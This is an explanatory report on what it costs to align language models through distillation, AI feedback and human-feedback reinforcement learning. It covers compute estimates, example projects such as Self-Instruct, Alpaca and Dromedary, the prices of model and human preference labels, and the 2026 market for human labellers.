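# What it costs to align a language model by distillation and by reinforcement learning from human feedback

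## How the two approaches work and where each spends money

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. To turn the resulting base model into an assistant that answers questions and declines dangerous requests, they train it again on a much smaller set of examples. They can pay people to write and judge answers for this second stage, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or have another model do that work, as in distillation. The choice affects how much they spend on wages and computing, and how long they wait for a finished model.

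### What a base model lacks

A model can be very good at predicting web text and poor at following instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They asked GPT-3, an OpenAI base model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), in French, for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story assignments instead of a story, which is a sensible continuation if the request came from a page of writing exercises. InstructGPT, the same model after the second round of training, wrote the story. The researchers chose this prompt to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often GPT-3 failed in this way.

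The cost literature mostly uses a practical definition of "alignment" from the AI company Anthropic, though the term has broader meanings elsewhere. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) defines an aligned model as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful model makes a clear attempt at the task and asks for details it needs. An honest model gives accurate information and is right about 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. A harmless model avoids offensive or discriminatory output and politely refuses dangerous requests, such as help building a bomb.

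Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict when a user asks for something dangerous, so somebody has to decide which takes priority. Ouyang and colleagues told their labellers to prioritise helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. They also measured truthfulness instead of honesty, because nobody could inspect what the model "believed".

Alignment is expensive to supervise because judging whether a refusal was tactful, for example, takes a person or a model that imitates one, whereas a short program can check the answer to an arithmetic problem. Many published cost figures for training methods come from mathematical reasoning, where checking is nearly free, so they do not apply directly to alignment.

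### RLHF in three stages

The procedure used by Ouyang and colleagues became standard. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test, and trained GPT-3 in three stages.

1. **Demonstrations.** Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, about 13,000 of them in the training set. The model then learned to imitate the answers, by adjustments that made each token of the human text more probable. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT).
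2. **Preference labels and a reward model.** For some 33,000 further prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine model-written answers from best to worst. A ranking of K answers yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, so one sitting produced between 6 and 36 preference labels, each a judgement of which of two answers is better. The researchers trained a second, smaller model of 6 billion parameters on these pairs to give any answer a score.
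3. **Reinforcement learning.** The SFT model wrote answers to about 31,000 new prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted the SFT model towards answers that score well. An answer that a model generates during its own training is a rollout.

The loss for the reward model in the second stage is short. If r(better) and r(worse) are the scores of the two answers in a pair, training minimises

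loss = −log σ( r(better) − r(worse) )

where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The gap between two scores therefore stands for the log odds that a person would prefer the first answer. The labels are noisy, since the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Pairs from one ranking also overlap heavily, so 36 of them carry much less information than 36 independent judgements.

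In the third stage the model could drift towards answers that get high scores from the reward model without being any good. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward, proportional to log( p(new) / p(SFT) ), where p(new) and p(SFT) are the probabilities that the new model and the original SFT model assign to the same answer. The penalty requires extra computation, because a frozen copy of the SFT model has to process every rollout too.

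The third stage used no human labels. Once trained, the reward model can score a million answers without more contractor time, so the spending shifts from labor to computing. Ouyang and colleagues put the SFT run for the 175-billion-parameter model at 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the reinforcement learning run at 60, against 3,640 for the original training of GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations a second.) Reinforcement learning took about twelve times as much computing as SFT, but less than 2% of what GPT-3's original training took.

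A team can partly choose how much it spends on managing its labellers. Ouyang and colleagues wrote detailed instructions for each task, ran an onboarding process and answered questions in a shared chat room. Anthropic's first large RLHF project, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.

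### Distillation from probabilities and from answers

Distillation began as a way to shrink models. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a small network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of a large one, the teacher. The teacher's probabilities for wrong answers contain information that an ordinary label, such as "BMW", leaves out. An image classifier may give a picture of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is many times larger than the chance that it is a carrot. On handwritten digits, the large network made 67 test errors and a small one trained without its probabilities made 146. A small network of the same size that also learned to match those probabilities made 74.

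Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, adapted the method to text, for machine translation, and tried two main forms. In the first, the student matches the teacher's probabilities at every position. With q(k) for the teacher's probability of token k and p(k) for the student's, the loss at one position is

loss = −Σ q(k) log p(k), summed over every token k in the vocabulary.

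In the other form, which needs no probabilities, the developer trains a teacher, has it write an output for every training input, and then trains the student on those outputs as if people had written them. This form worked better than the first on English-to-German translation.

Distillation on the teacher's full distribution and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on its sampled text are closely related, as *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) explains. Replacing the sum over the vocabulary with the single token the teacher sampled, and dropping a term that does not depend on the student, gives −log p(token), the ordinary SFT loss. The developer no longer has to compute the teacher's full distribution at each position, but loses the information in the tokens the teacher nearly chose. Imitating a human demonstration is therefore the same training procedure as imitating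 a teacher's answer, except that a person wrote the text.

Lambert points out in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of a book on RLHF, that training a student to match a teacher's probabilities requires access to those probabilities, and often requires both models to use the same tokenizer. Matching the teacher's answers requires only the text, and most people who work on language models now use "distillation" to mean this method. In self-generated instruction pipelines, a model writes the instructions as well as the answers.

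The teacher does not have to be larger than the student. Askell and colleagues prompted a base model with 14 invented conversations with a well-behaved assistant, about 4,600 words in all, and it behaved better. They then trained the model to give the same probabilities without the conversations as it had given with them. The teacher and student began as the same network, and the human contribution was the conversations, which two of the researchers had written without much polishing.

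### Two choices inside one comparison

A developer choosing between distillation and RLHF makes two separate decisions. The first is whether people or a model supply the training signal. The second is whether the student learns by imitating finished text or by reinforcement learning on its own answers. All four combinations exist.

| | Student imitates finished answers | Student learns from scores on its own answers |
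|---|---|---|
| **People supply the signal** | SFT on human demonstrations | RLHF |
| **A model supplies the signal** | Distillation from teacher answers | AI feedback (RLAIF) |

AI feedback works like RLHF, except that a model supplies the preference labels or scores. The name comes from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which describes a method with two phases. In the first, a model criticises and rewrites its own harmful answers using about ten written principles, and the developers fine-tune it on the rewritten versions. In the second, a model picks the better of two answers according to a principle, and the developers train a reward model on those picks and then run reinforcement learning as usual. *Constitutional AI* used AI labels for harmlessness but kept human labels for helpfulness.

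The two approaches overlap. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, describe training a reward model on AI labels as a form of distillation. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Large Language Model Post-Training*, sort methods by whether the training text comes from outside or from the student model, and treat the kind of signal attached to that text separately. Their classification can therefore include on-policy distillation, which Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, define as teacher guidance on text that the student generates.

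Switching from RLHF to distillation from answers changes both the source of the labels and the training method. If the bill falls by 90%, that figure alone doesn't show whether the saving came from replacing human labellers or from dropping reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues kept reinforcement learning and changed only the source of the labels, so their comparison isolates the effect of that change.

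Some early evidence suggests why a developer might collect preferences even though imitation is simpler. Askell and colleagues found that models trained on preferences were better at picking out the better answer than models trained by imitation when quality came in many grades, as with summaries. They found little difference when the data held only pass or fail. The test measured how well the models judged answers rather than how well they wrote them, but judging answers is what a reward model is used for.

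### The cost equation

The same terms make up the bill for every cell of the table:

**total = fixed costs + human labels × price + teacher tokens × price + student rollouts + training + evaluation**

Fixed costs are what a team pays before it gets its first useful label or token: software, instructions, screening and onboarding of labellers, failed runs, and the teacher model if the team has to build one. Human labels include written demonstrations and preferences, which have different prices. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs around $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, while one from a leading model costs less than a cent. At those prices, 30,000 preference labels would cost around $30,000 or more from humans and less than $300 from a model.

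Teacher tokens cover both the text a teacher writes for a student to imitate and the text it reads and writes when acting as a judge. Judging can take more tokens than expected. Lee and colleagues found that the order of two answers affected the model's judgment, so they had it judge each pair twice, once in each order, and averaged the results.

RLHF requires heavy spending on human labels, rollouts and training, but none on teacher tokens. Distillation from answers requires no rollouts, and spending on human labels can fall to almost nothing. AI feedback still requires rollouts but replaces human labels with AI-generated ones. All of these methods require evaluation, which in alignment often means paying people again. Ouyang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both used human raters to find out whether their models had improved.

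### Counting the computing

The computing terms can be estimated in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. As a rule of thumb, a model uses about 2N FLOPs to process or generate one token and about 6N to train on one, where N is the number of active parameters. These are the parameters the model uses for a given token, which in some models are only a fraction of the total.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, counts one multiplication and one addition per token for each of the N active parameters, or 2N operations per token. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter and takes about twice as many operations, bringing the total to 6N. The figure of 3,640 petaflop/s-days for GPT-3 comes from this rule, so it leaves out failed runs and idle chips.

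Both rules leave out the computation that relates each token to the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), an earlier source for the same rules, treats this computation as minor when the text is much shorter than twelve times the model's internal width. The rules therefore underestimate the computation needed for small models processing long texts.

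For example, a teacher model with 32 billion parameters might generate 100 million tokens of answers, and a student model with 8 billion parameters might train on them once.

- Teacher writing: 2 × 32 billion × 100 million = 6.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs
- Student training: 6 × 8 billion × 100 million = 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs

The total is 1.12 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, or 0.13 petaflop/s-days. In GPU-hours, the other common unit, that is just under eight on a chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The actual time would be somewhat longer, because generating tokens one after another uses less of a chip's capacity than training does. The teacher accounts for more than half of the computing. If the student trains on the same answers three times, its computing triples and the teacher's doesn't change.

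For reinforcement learning, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, count 2N FLOPs per token for the rollout, 2N for the frozen reference copy and 6N for the update, for a total of 10N, or 8N without the reference. Their experiments used chess puzzles that were checked automatically, so they needed no reward model. In RLHF, a reward model of 8 billion parameters would add 2 × 8 billion FLOPs per token. For the same student and 100 million rollout tokens, the total is 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, fairly close to the distillation total, though this leaves out the extra network that PPO trains to predict rewards. In this example the two approaches use similar amounts of compute per token, so the difference in total compute depends mostly on how many tokens each one needs.

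All of these are marginal costs of one more run, and they exclude the cost of making the teacher. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) splits the computing for distillation into student training, teacher inference and teacher training, and counts the last two only if they haven't already been done. Its experiments train models from scratch rather than align them, but the same accounting applies. The paper cites a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. At that rate, training the 32-billion-parameter teacher would have taken 640 billion tokens and 1.2 × 10²³ FLOPs, roughly 11,000 times the computing used by the distillation run itself.

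## The case for distillation: training data written by models for cents

A team can buy answers from an existing model by the token without paying to train it, and a few hundred dollars buys tens of thousands of training examples. Supporters of distillation base their case on this low price. Most university groups and small companies can't afford to hire, train and supervise labellers, but a model can write or judge an answer for around a cent. It can also finish a large batch within a day and redo it if the instructions turn out to be bad. Lambert adds that the low price let people who couldn't previously afford RLHF research run their own experiments, and he recommends that newcomers try AI feedback first.

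Three projects from 2022 and 2023 achieved a lot on small budgets. Their models are long out of date, but later pipelines reuse many of their steps.

### Self-Instruct: 52,000 instructions for $600

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *SELF-INSTRUCT*, had GPT-3 write the data that would teach GPT-3 to follow instructions. The human contribution was 175 seed tasks, which the researchers and their labmates wrote themselves. Each consisted of an instruction and one worked example. From there the pipeline ran in a loop:

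1. The program drew eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by the model, and listed them in a prompt as tasks 1 to 8. GPT-3 continued the list with new tasks.
2. GPT-3 then decided whether each new instruction was a classification task, meaning one with a small fixed set of possible answers. The prompt for this contained 31 examples that the researchers had already sorted.
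3. For an ordinary task, GPT-3 wrote an input, if the task needed one, and then the answer. For a classification task it wrote the possible answers first and then an input to fit each one. Without this reversal the inputs leaned towards one answer: for a task about detecting grammar errors, GPT-3 usually wrote grammatical sentences.
4. A filter removed near-duplicates. A new instruction entered the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every instruction already there was below 0.7. (ROUGE-L measures how long a sequence of words two texts share in the same order.) Simpler rules removed tasks about images or graphs, examples that gave different answers to the same input, and answers that merely repeated the input.

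The loop produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples, since some instructions had several examples. OpenAI charged two cents per thousand tokens at the time, and the dataset cost about $600, or 0.7 cents per example. At that rate, $600 bought about 30 million tokens, but the finished dataset contains only about 3 million words. Most of the money must have gone on the sample tasks repeated in every prompt and on text that the filter threw away. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on the dataset through OpenAI's own service cost another $338. New users can't fine-tune a model this way today because OpenAI has closed the service to them, according to its *Flagship models* price list.

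The data was cheap, but much of it was bad. One of the researchers checked 200 random examples and found that 92% of the instructions made sense, but only 58% of the answers were acceptable. Every part was valid in 54% of the examples, so a fully valid example cost about 1.3 cents.

Training on this data still raised GPT-3's score from 6.8 to 39.9 on 119 language tasks that the model had not seen, measured by ROUGE-L overlap with reference answers. An early InstructGPT model, text-davinci-001, scored 40.8. When the researchers graded answers to 252 new instructions by hand, their model came within five percentage points of text-davinci-001. OpenAI had made text-davinci-001 by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations, without reinforcement learning, so the experiment compared model-written examples with human-written ones and did not test RLHF. The researchers also measured only whether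 the model followed instructions, not whether it refused dangerous ones.

Wang and colleagues might have been able to spend even less, because the gains nearly stopped after 16,000 instructions, under a third of the total. Better answers helped more than additional instructions. When a stronger InstructGPT model rewrote all the answers, the resulting model did 10% better in the human evaluation.

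### Alpaca: an assistant on an academic budget

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues started from that last idea in *Alpaca*, a 2023 Stanford project. They used the same 175 seed tasks but simplified the pipeline and had text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions, write the new tasks and answers. The 52,000 examples cost less than $500, or under a cent each.

The student model was LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Training took three hours on eight A100 chips, or 24 GPU-hours, which cost less than $100 from most cloud providers at the time. Five of the authors then compared answers from the trained model, Alpaca, and its teacher, text-davinci-003, without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. The result surprised the researchers, who warned that their evaluation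 was small and not very varied.

Taori and colleagues argued for building the model on safety grounds. Assistants such as ChatGPT produced falsehoods, stereotypes and toxic text, and academics could do little about these problems because they had no model of similar ability that they could study. With a recipe costing under $600, a university group could make its own assistant and run controlled experiments on how the training data affected it. The model can be somewhat worse than one trained on human labels and still serve this purpose, as long as it fails in similar ways.

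Alpaca's developers did not consider it fit for general use. They prohibited commercial use, partly because of licence terms and partly because they had not designed adequate safety measures. They later took down the public demo, citing hosting costs and their inadequate content filters. The $600 is a marginal cost that excludes the researchers' time, the pretraining of LLaMA and everything OpenAI had spent on the teacher model.

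### SELF-ALIGN: sixteen principles and no aligned teacher

Alpaca's low cost excludes what OpenAI had paid for the human labels used to train its teacher. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) raised this objection in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* and tried to do without such a teacher. They used a LLaMA base model with 65 billion parameters as both teacher and student. They named the method SELF-ALIGN and the resulting assistant Dromedary.

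People wrote fewer than 300 lines of text for Dromedary: 195 seed prompts, 16 principles and five worked examples. Sun and colleagues compare this with 77,000 human annotations for InstructGPT and 52,000 examples written by a teacher model for Alpaca.

The seed prompts included the 175 from Self-Instruct and 20 meant to elicit questions that a model can't answer or is likely to get wrong, such as ones about future events. The base model generated a large set of questions from these prompts, then answered each one with the 16 principles and the five examples in its prompt. The examples showed how to reason about the principles before answering. In one, a user asks who is president of the United States in 2025, and the assistant first notes that its knowledge ends in 2021 and that the principles on helpfulness, candour and dated knowledge apply.

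Next, the researchers fine-tuned the base model on its own answers, with the principles, examples and intermediate reasoning removed. Askell and colleagues did something similar with their invented conversations. The model learned to behave as though the principles were in its prompt, which saved more than 1,700 tokens on every request. It also did better on alignment benchmarks than the prompted model whose answers it was trained on. But its answers were often too short, and sometimes it recited a Wikipedia passage instead of addressing the question. A final round of the same kind of training taught it to write longer answers.

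Sun and colleagues report that Dromedary beat both text-davinci-003 and Alpaca on several benchmarks. The line count somewhat understates the method's cost, because it measures human labour and leaves out the computing. A 65-billion-parameter model had to write every answer, and the researchers had to fine-tune it twice.

Their better argument is that written principles give people more control over a model's behaviour. Sixteen principles fit on a page, so people can examine and debate each one, which nobody could do with 77,000 annotations. A team that wants different behaviour can edit a principle and generate the data again. The researchers brainstormed their principles for research purposes and suggested that a wider group of stakeholders rewrite them in future.

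### The price of one preference label

All three projects used models to write answers. For reinforcement learning a team needs preference labels, and Lee and colleagues worked out what one costs when a model supplies it. In their summarisation task, the judge read an average of 830 tokens (instructions, a Reddit post and two summaries) and wrote a 61-token explanation before choosing. It did this twice, with the summaries in each order. They used GPT-4's 2023 prices of $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens:

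cost per label = 2 × (830 × $0.00003 + 61 × $0.00006) = $0.057

To estimate the human price, Lee and colleagues took the middle of Google Cloud's range for classification work, about 11 cents per 50 words. The post and summaries averaged 304 words, so a human label would cost $0.67, nearly twelve times as much as a model's. The comparison leaves out the cost of training annotators and of setting up the model as a judge. It also doesn't show what the researchers spent, because their labels came from PaLM 2, one of Google's own models.

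Prices have changed since. In late November 2026, OpenAI listed GPT-6.2 Astra, its strongest general model, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. It listed the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 and $10, and GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50. With the same token counts, a label costs 1.8 cents from Astra, less than half a cent from Sol and about a fiftieth of a cent from Luna. The human label, at $0.67, costs 37 times as much as Astra's, about 150 times as much as Sol's and nearly 3,000 times as much as Luna's.

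Those sums assume a judge that writes 61 tokens. Many current models reason at length before they answer, and OpenAI bills the hidden reasoning as output. In *EXECRETRIEVAL*, Kapoor and Khan (2026) had GPT-5.4 write programming exercises at a high reasoning setting, and it used an average of 6,341 reasoning tokens per exercise. Writing and testing code is harder than comparing two summaries, so this is probably high for a judge. The table adds this figure, and a lower one of 2,000 tokens, to each of the two passes.

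| Judge | Short explanation only | With 2,000 reasoning tokens | With 6,341 reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.018 | $0.18 | $0.53 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.0045 | $0.045 | $0.13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.0002 | $0.002 | $0.007 |

Long reasoning cuts Astra's saving per label from 65 cents to 14, and the saving disappears at about 8,200 output tokens per pass. Even in the last column, Sol still costs a fifth as much as a person, and Luna about a hundredth.

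Lambert's figures for 2026, less than a cent for an AI label and from $1 to more than $10 for a human one, agree with part of this table. They assume that the judge is GPT-4o, an older model. A label from Sol with a short explanation also costs less than a cent, but a label from Astra always costs at least a cent. The ratio depends just as much on the price of the human label. Astra with long reasoning costs about half as much as a $1 human label and a nineteenth as much as a $10 one. So the usual claim that AI labels cost a hundredth as much as human ones holds when the judge is a small model or writes little, or when the alternative is an expensive expert.

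A team can pay less by accepting slower responses. OpenAI takes 30% off eligible background requests if it can take up to two hours to complete them, and 40% off if it can take up to eight. The 40% discount reduces Astra's 53 cents to about 32.

A judge may not need to reason for so long. Lee and colleagues found that asking for an explanation consistently made the labels agree better with human ones. But when they sampled 16 explanations per pass and averaged the verdicts, which cost roughly eight to sixteen times as much as a single explanation, or more, agreement fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how much randomness they allowed. Those 2023 models lacked today's training in reasoning, so the result may not carry over. Still, it suggests that a team should check a few hundred labels against human judgements before paying for more tokens.

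Prices have fallen most for small models. From GPT-4 in 2023 to Astra, the input price fell by almost three quarters but the output price fell by only a third, and output accounts for nearly all the cost of a judge that reasons at length. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80% and left the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful version, unchanged. GPT-6 Luna now costs half as much per input token as GPT-5.6 Luna did after that cut.

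Cheap labels also make it affordable to start over. Suppose a team collects 30,000 preference labels and then discovers that its instructions rewarded flattery. Relabelling everything costs about $136 using Sol with short explanations. With long reasoning, it costs about $3,900 using Sol and almost $16,000 using Astra. Paying people $1 a label costs $30,000, plus the time to brief them again.

Buying more labels from an AI judge doesn't correct the judge's bias, however. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. If a judge prefers long answers, buying ten times as many labels from it only measures that preference more precisely.

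### From cents per example to whole datasets

The price of a call and the price of a usable example differ, because pipelines discard much of what they generate:

cost per usable example = cost per attempt ÷ share of attempts kept

In *SEDI-INSTRUCT*, Kim, Kim and Lee (2025) tried to keep a larger share of the generated instructions. They found that Self-Instruct had to generate 24,000 instructions to keep 10,000. They loosened the similarity threshold from 0.7 to 0.85, so that the filter discarded about 20% of instructions instead of about half. To stop the extra near-duplicates from skewing the training, they sorted the instructions into clusters and built each training batch from one instruction per cluster. During generation, their pipeline also replaced seed tasks that kept producing instructions the filter rejected.

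This cut the number of calls and the cost of the data by 36%. The paper also reports a 5.2% gain in accuracy over Self-Instruct, but the average score across four benchmarks rose only from 46.1 to 46.9. The 5.2% matches the mean of the four relative gains, and most of it comes from one benchmark, where the share of answers preferred over GPT-4's rose from 4.6% to 5.4%. The looser filter seems to have saved money without hurting performance.

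The saving is small in dollars. Kim and colleagues paid $1.50 per million tokens, and at that price the 30 million tokens behind Self-Instruct would have cost $45. Cutting 36% from that saves $16. More important for alignment, the trained model in their case studies answered harmful requests. They gave little thought to safety when designing the pipeline and did not ask for refusals anywhere in it. Adding a safety prompt prevented the dangerous answers they tested, but a team that wants to train refusal into the model must also pay to generate examples of it.

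Datasets have grown much faster than filters have improved. Lambert estimates that Alpaca's dataset has about 10 million training tokens, Tülu 3, an open post-training dataset, about 500 million, and OpenThoughts 3, a set of reasoning examples, about 10 billion. At GPT-6.2 Sol's list price, generating that many tokens would cost roughly $100, $5,000 and $100,000, respectively. The last figure is for capability data, in which answers include long worked solutions. Ordinary alignment examples are shorter, but a developer who wants a model to reason about its principles before answering, as Dromedary's teacher did, will pay for that reasoning in every example.

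Kapoor and Khan generated a more demanding kind of example: exercises that each contain a short Python function, seven to ten tests and, in nearly all cases, four copies of the function with a planted bug. Generating 926 of them cost $108.53 at list price, or just under 12 cents each, and hidden reasoning made up 83% of the output. The total covers only exercises that passed every check and went into the released dataset. In an earlier, less expensive attempt with two Claude Sonnet models, 127 of 400 supposedly buggy functions worked. With GPT-5.4 and a stricter prompt, 3 of 4,112 did.

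These exercises are for a benchmark of code search and are unrelated to alignment. In *CUA-GYM*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a much larger dataset, also unrelated to alignment, to train agents that operate a computer. Each of its 32,112 tasks has an instruction, a starting state for the computer and a program that scores the result. The researchers estimate that an expert needs hours to write one by hand. At two hours each, the full set would take one person more than 30 working years.

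Their pipeline divides the work among several models. One sets up the starting state and the correctly finished state on two virtual machines. Another writes the scoring program without seeing the first model's scripts, so the program has to check whether the task is done rather than look for the first model's steps. They repeat this until the program can tell the two states apart. A panel of models then votes on whether the task is clear and feasible, and another model attempts it. Each example takes many model calls, whereas Alpaca's pipeline could produce several examples in one.

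Most of that expense goes on making sure each task can be scored reliably and automatically. After that, scoring another attempt requires no human or model judge. Alignment data can rarely be scored this way, so a team has to keep paying a judge for each new comparison or train a reward model to imitate one.

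## The case for human feedback: what it costs and what it buys

The largest AI companies still buy human judgements in bulk, although models can supply judgements far more cheaply. Their best reason is that people supply information that no existing model has. Different people's mistakes also partly cancel out.

### What people add

A model that compares two answers can use only what it learned in training and what is in its prompt. A person can also report her own reaction, such as whether a refusal felt condescending or an explanation cleared up her confusion. That reaction is often what the developer wants to measure. Also, a laboratory that wants its next model to behave better than every current one has no better-behaved model to distill from.

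This argument supports human preferences more than human demonstrations. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert points out that people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they can write it, so their labels can train a model to write better than they can. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the model's answers were often as good as the ones annotators wrote by hand, so Meta moved its annotation effort towards preferences. Thomas Scialom, who led post-training at Meta, would now spend "100%" of a data budget on preferences and RLHF, according to *Futures of the data foundry business model*, an essay in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects.

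The claim about mistakes can be put in numbers. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Suppose every pair has a truly better answer, each contractor picks it with probability p, and their errors are independent. Two contractors then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73, which gives p ≈ 0.84.

At $1 a label, a majority vote of three such contractors costs $3 and is right about 93% of the time, while a vote of five costs $5 and is right about 97% of the time. A model with a systematic bias gains much less from repeated votes.

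Both assumptions are questionable, though. Lambert notes that people's preferences drift during labelling, depend on how the question is framed, and can be circular on complex material, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. People also share some biases, which more votes won't remove. And disagreement isn't always error. If half the labellers want blunt answers and half want gentle ones, a majority vote hides a real difference between users.

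Leading laboratories seem to regard this data as a competitive advantage. They almost never publish the instructions they give labellers, according to Lambert, and very few open models come with human preference data and the method for collecting it. Lambert names NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the best exceptions. Secrecy doesn't prove that the data is worth its price, but other companies pay for human preferences too. Arena, which runs a public leaderboard where people compare answers from competing models, reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within eight months of starting to sell such comparisons to businesses.

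### How a team buys preference labels

Collecting human feedback starts with finding a vendor. Good labellers are scarce, so vendors favour large budgets and famous customers, and a small newcomer may have to wait. Vendors often discount the first batches to win a customer.

The buyer and vendor then agree on written instructions, with rules for awkward cases and an order of priority for the qualities the buyer wants. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT were one of the first public examples. For mathematics and coding, the buyer has to book workers weeks ahead and can't easily postpone if its own software is late.

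The labels arrive in weekly batches. Interconnects describes a contract with a six-week delivery period at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The team spent the first weeks on calibration, checking whether labellers read the instructions as intended and making adjustments. It hoped to see its model improve by the fourth or fifth week, but this didn't happen because the team had never done RLHF with human preferences before and its training process wasn't ready. The contract continued, and in the last weeks people were labelling answers from models the team had little confidence in.

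Lambert's lecture puts a typical contract of this kind at about $500,000 and says that teams throw away much of the first batches. At $1 to $10 a label, that buys 50,000 to 500,000 labels. If the team discards the first two of six equal batches, each remaining label costs one and a half times the contract price per label. These figures reflect one practitioner's experience, and larger contracts vary widely.

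Spreading the labeling over weeks is useful because labels help most when they compare answers from the current version of the model. As training changes the model's answers, a reward model built on old comparisons becomes less reliable, so the team needs new ones. A team using AI labels has the same problem but can relabel overnight.

Default contract terms often forbid the buyer to release the data or anything made from it, sometimes in the fine print. This matters to a university group that wants others to check its work. Not all data is restricted this way. Hugging Face, for example, commissioned and published No Robots, a dataset of human-written instructions and answers. Interconnects also mentions vendors that delivered only after the buyer threatened legal or financial action.

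Llama 2 used 27,540 demonstrations, about twice as many as InstructGPT a year earlier. It also used more than 1.4 million comparisons, which Meta collected in 14 batches, while InstructGPT's 33,000 rankings had yielded between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. At $1 to $10 each, Llama 2's comparisons would cost between $1.4 million and $14 million today. Interconnects mentions data bills of $10 million and more for fine-tuning, near the top of that range.

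### Hourly wages and the price of a judgement

Most vendors pay by the hour, and the rates depend on the worker's profession. *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the labelling industry, reports that Surge AI, one of the largest vendors, pays general annotators about $30 an hour. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese account of people who train AI for a living, follows a writer who answered an advertisement for copywriting work starting at $45 an hour. The work was for Mercor, which recruits professionals to produce training data.

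Forbes gives $90 to $150 an hour as the typical rate for Mercor's experts. That figure apparently comes from Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, who sells their time. The highest rates come from recruiters' advertisements that Bloomberg collected in October 2026 and PYMNTS summarised in *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

| Worker | Reported pay per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|
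| General annotator, Surge AI | about $30 | *Feeding the machine* |
| Copywriter, Mercor | from $45 | 凤凰网 |
| Typical expert, Mercor | $90–150 | Forbes |
| Software engineer | up to $120 | PYMNTS |
| Condensed matter physicist | $170 | PYMNTS |
| Civil rights attorney | up to $400 | PYMNTS |

Mercor passes on about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, so its customers pay roughly $1.50 for every dollar of wages. If Surge has a similar margin, an annotator who earns $30 an hour costs the buyer $45 an hour, and $1 buys 80 seconds of work. That is enough time to compare two short answers but not to check the facts in two long ones. At the same markup, an attorney who earns $400 an hour costs the buyer $600 an hour, so a ten-minute comparison costs $100.

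These sums explain much of the wide range in quoted label prices. A dollar is realistic for a non-specialist's quick judgement about tone or helpfulness. A judgement about whether a model's legal advice is safe to follow may cost a hundred times as much.

### The market in 2026

Mercor has the best public figures of any vendor. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, which draws on the company's financial documents, reports gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. Makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build on, supplied about 91% of the first-half revenue. Mercor's main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

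The contractors' share appears in a Chinese summary of that report, 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, where the 70% is wrongly given as year-on-year growth. Two-thirds of $614 million is about $410 million. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after such direct costs, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. The company forecasts 46% for 2027, which implies it expects to pay out a smaller share.

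High hourly rates don't mean high earnings. Mercor claims that around 30,000 professionals work on its platform in a given week. Spread over 26 weeks, $410 million in revenue comes to about $525 a week for each of them, or about five hours of work at $100 an hour. This is a rough average, since the headcount and the revenue come from different dates, but it suggests that most of these people work part-time or earn less than the advertised rates.

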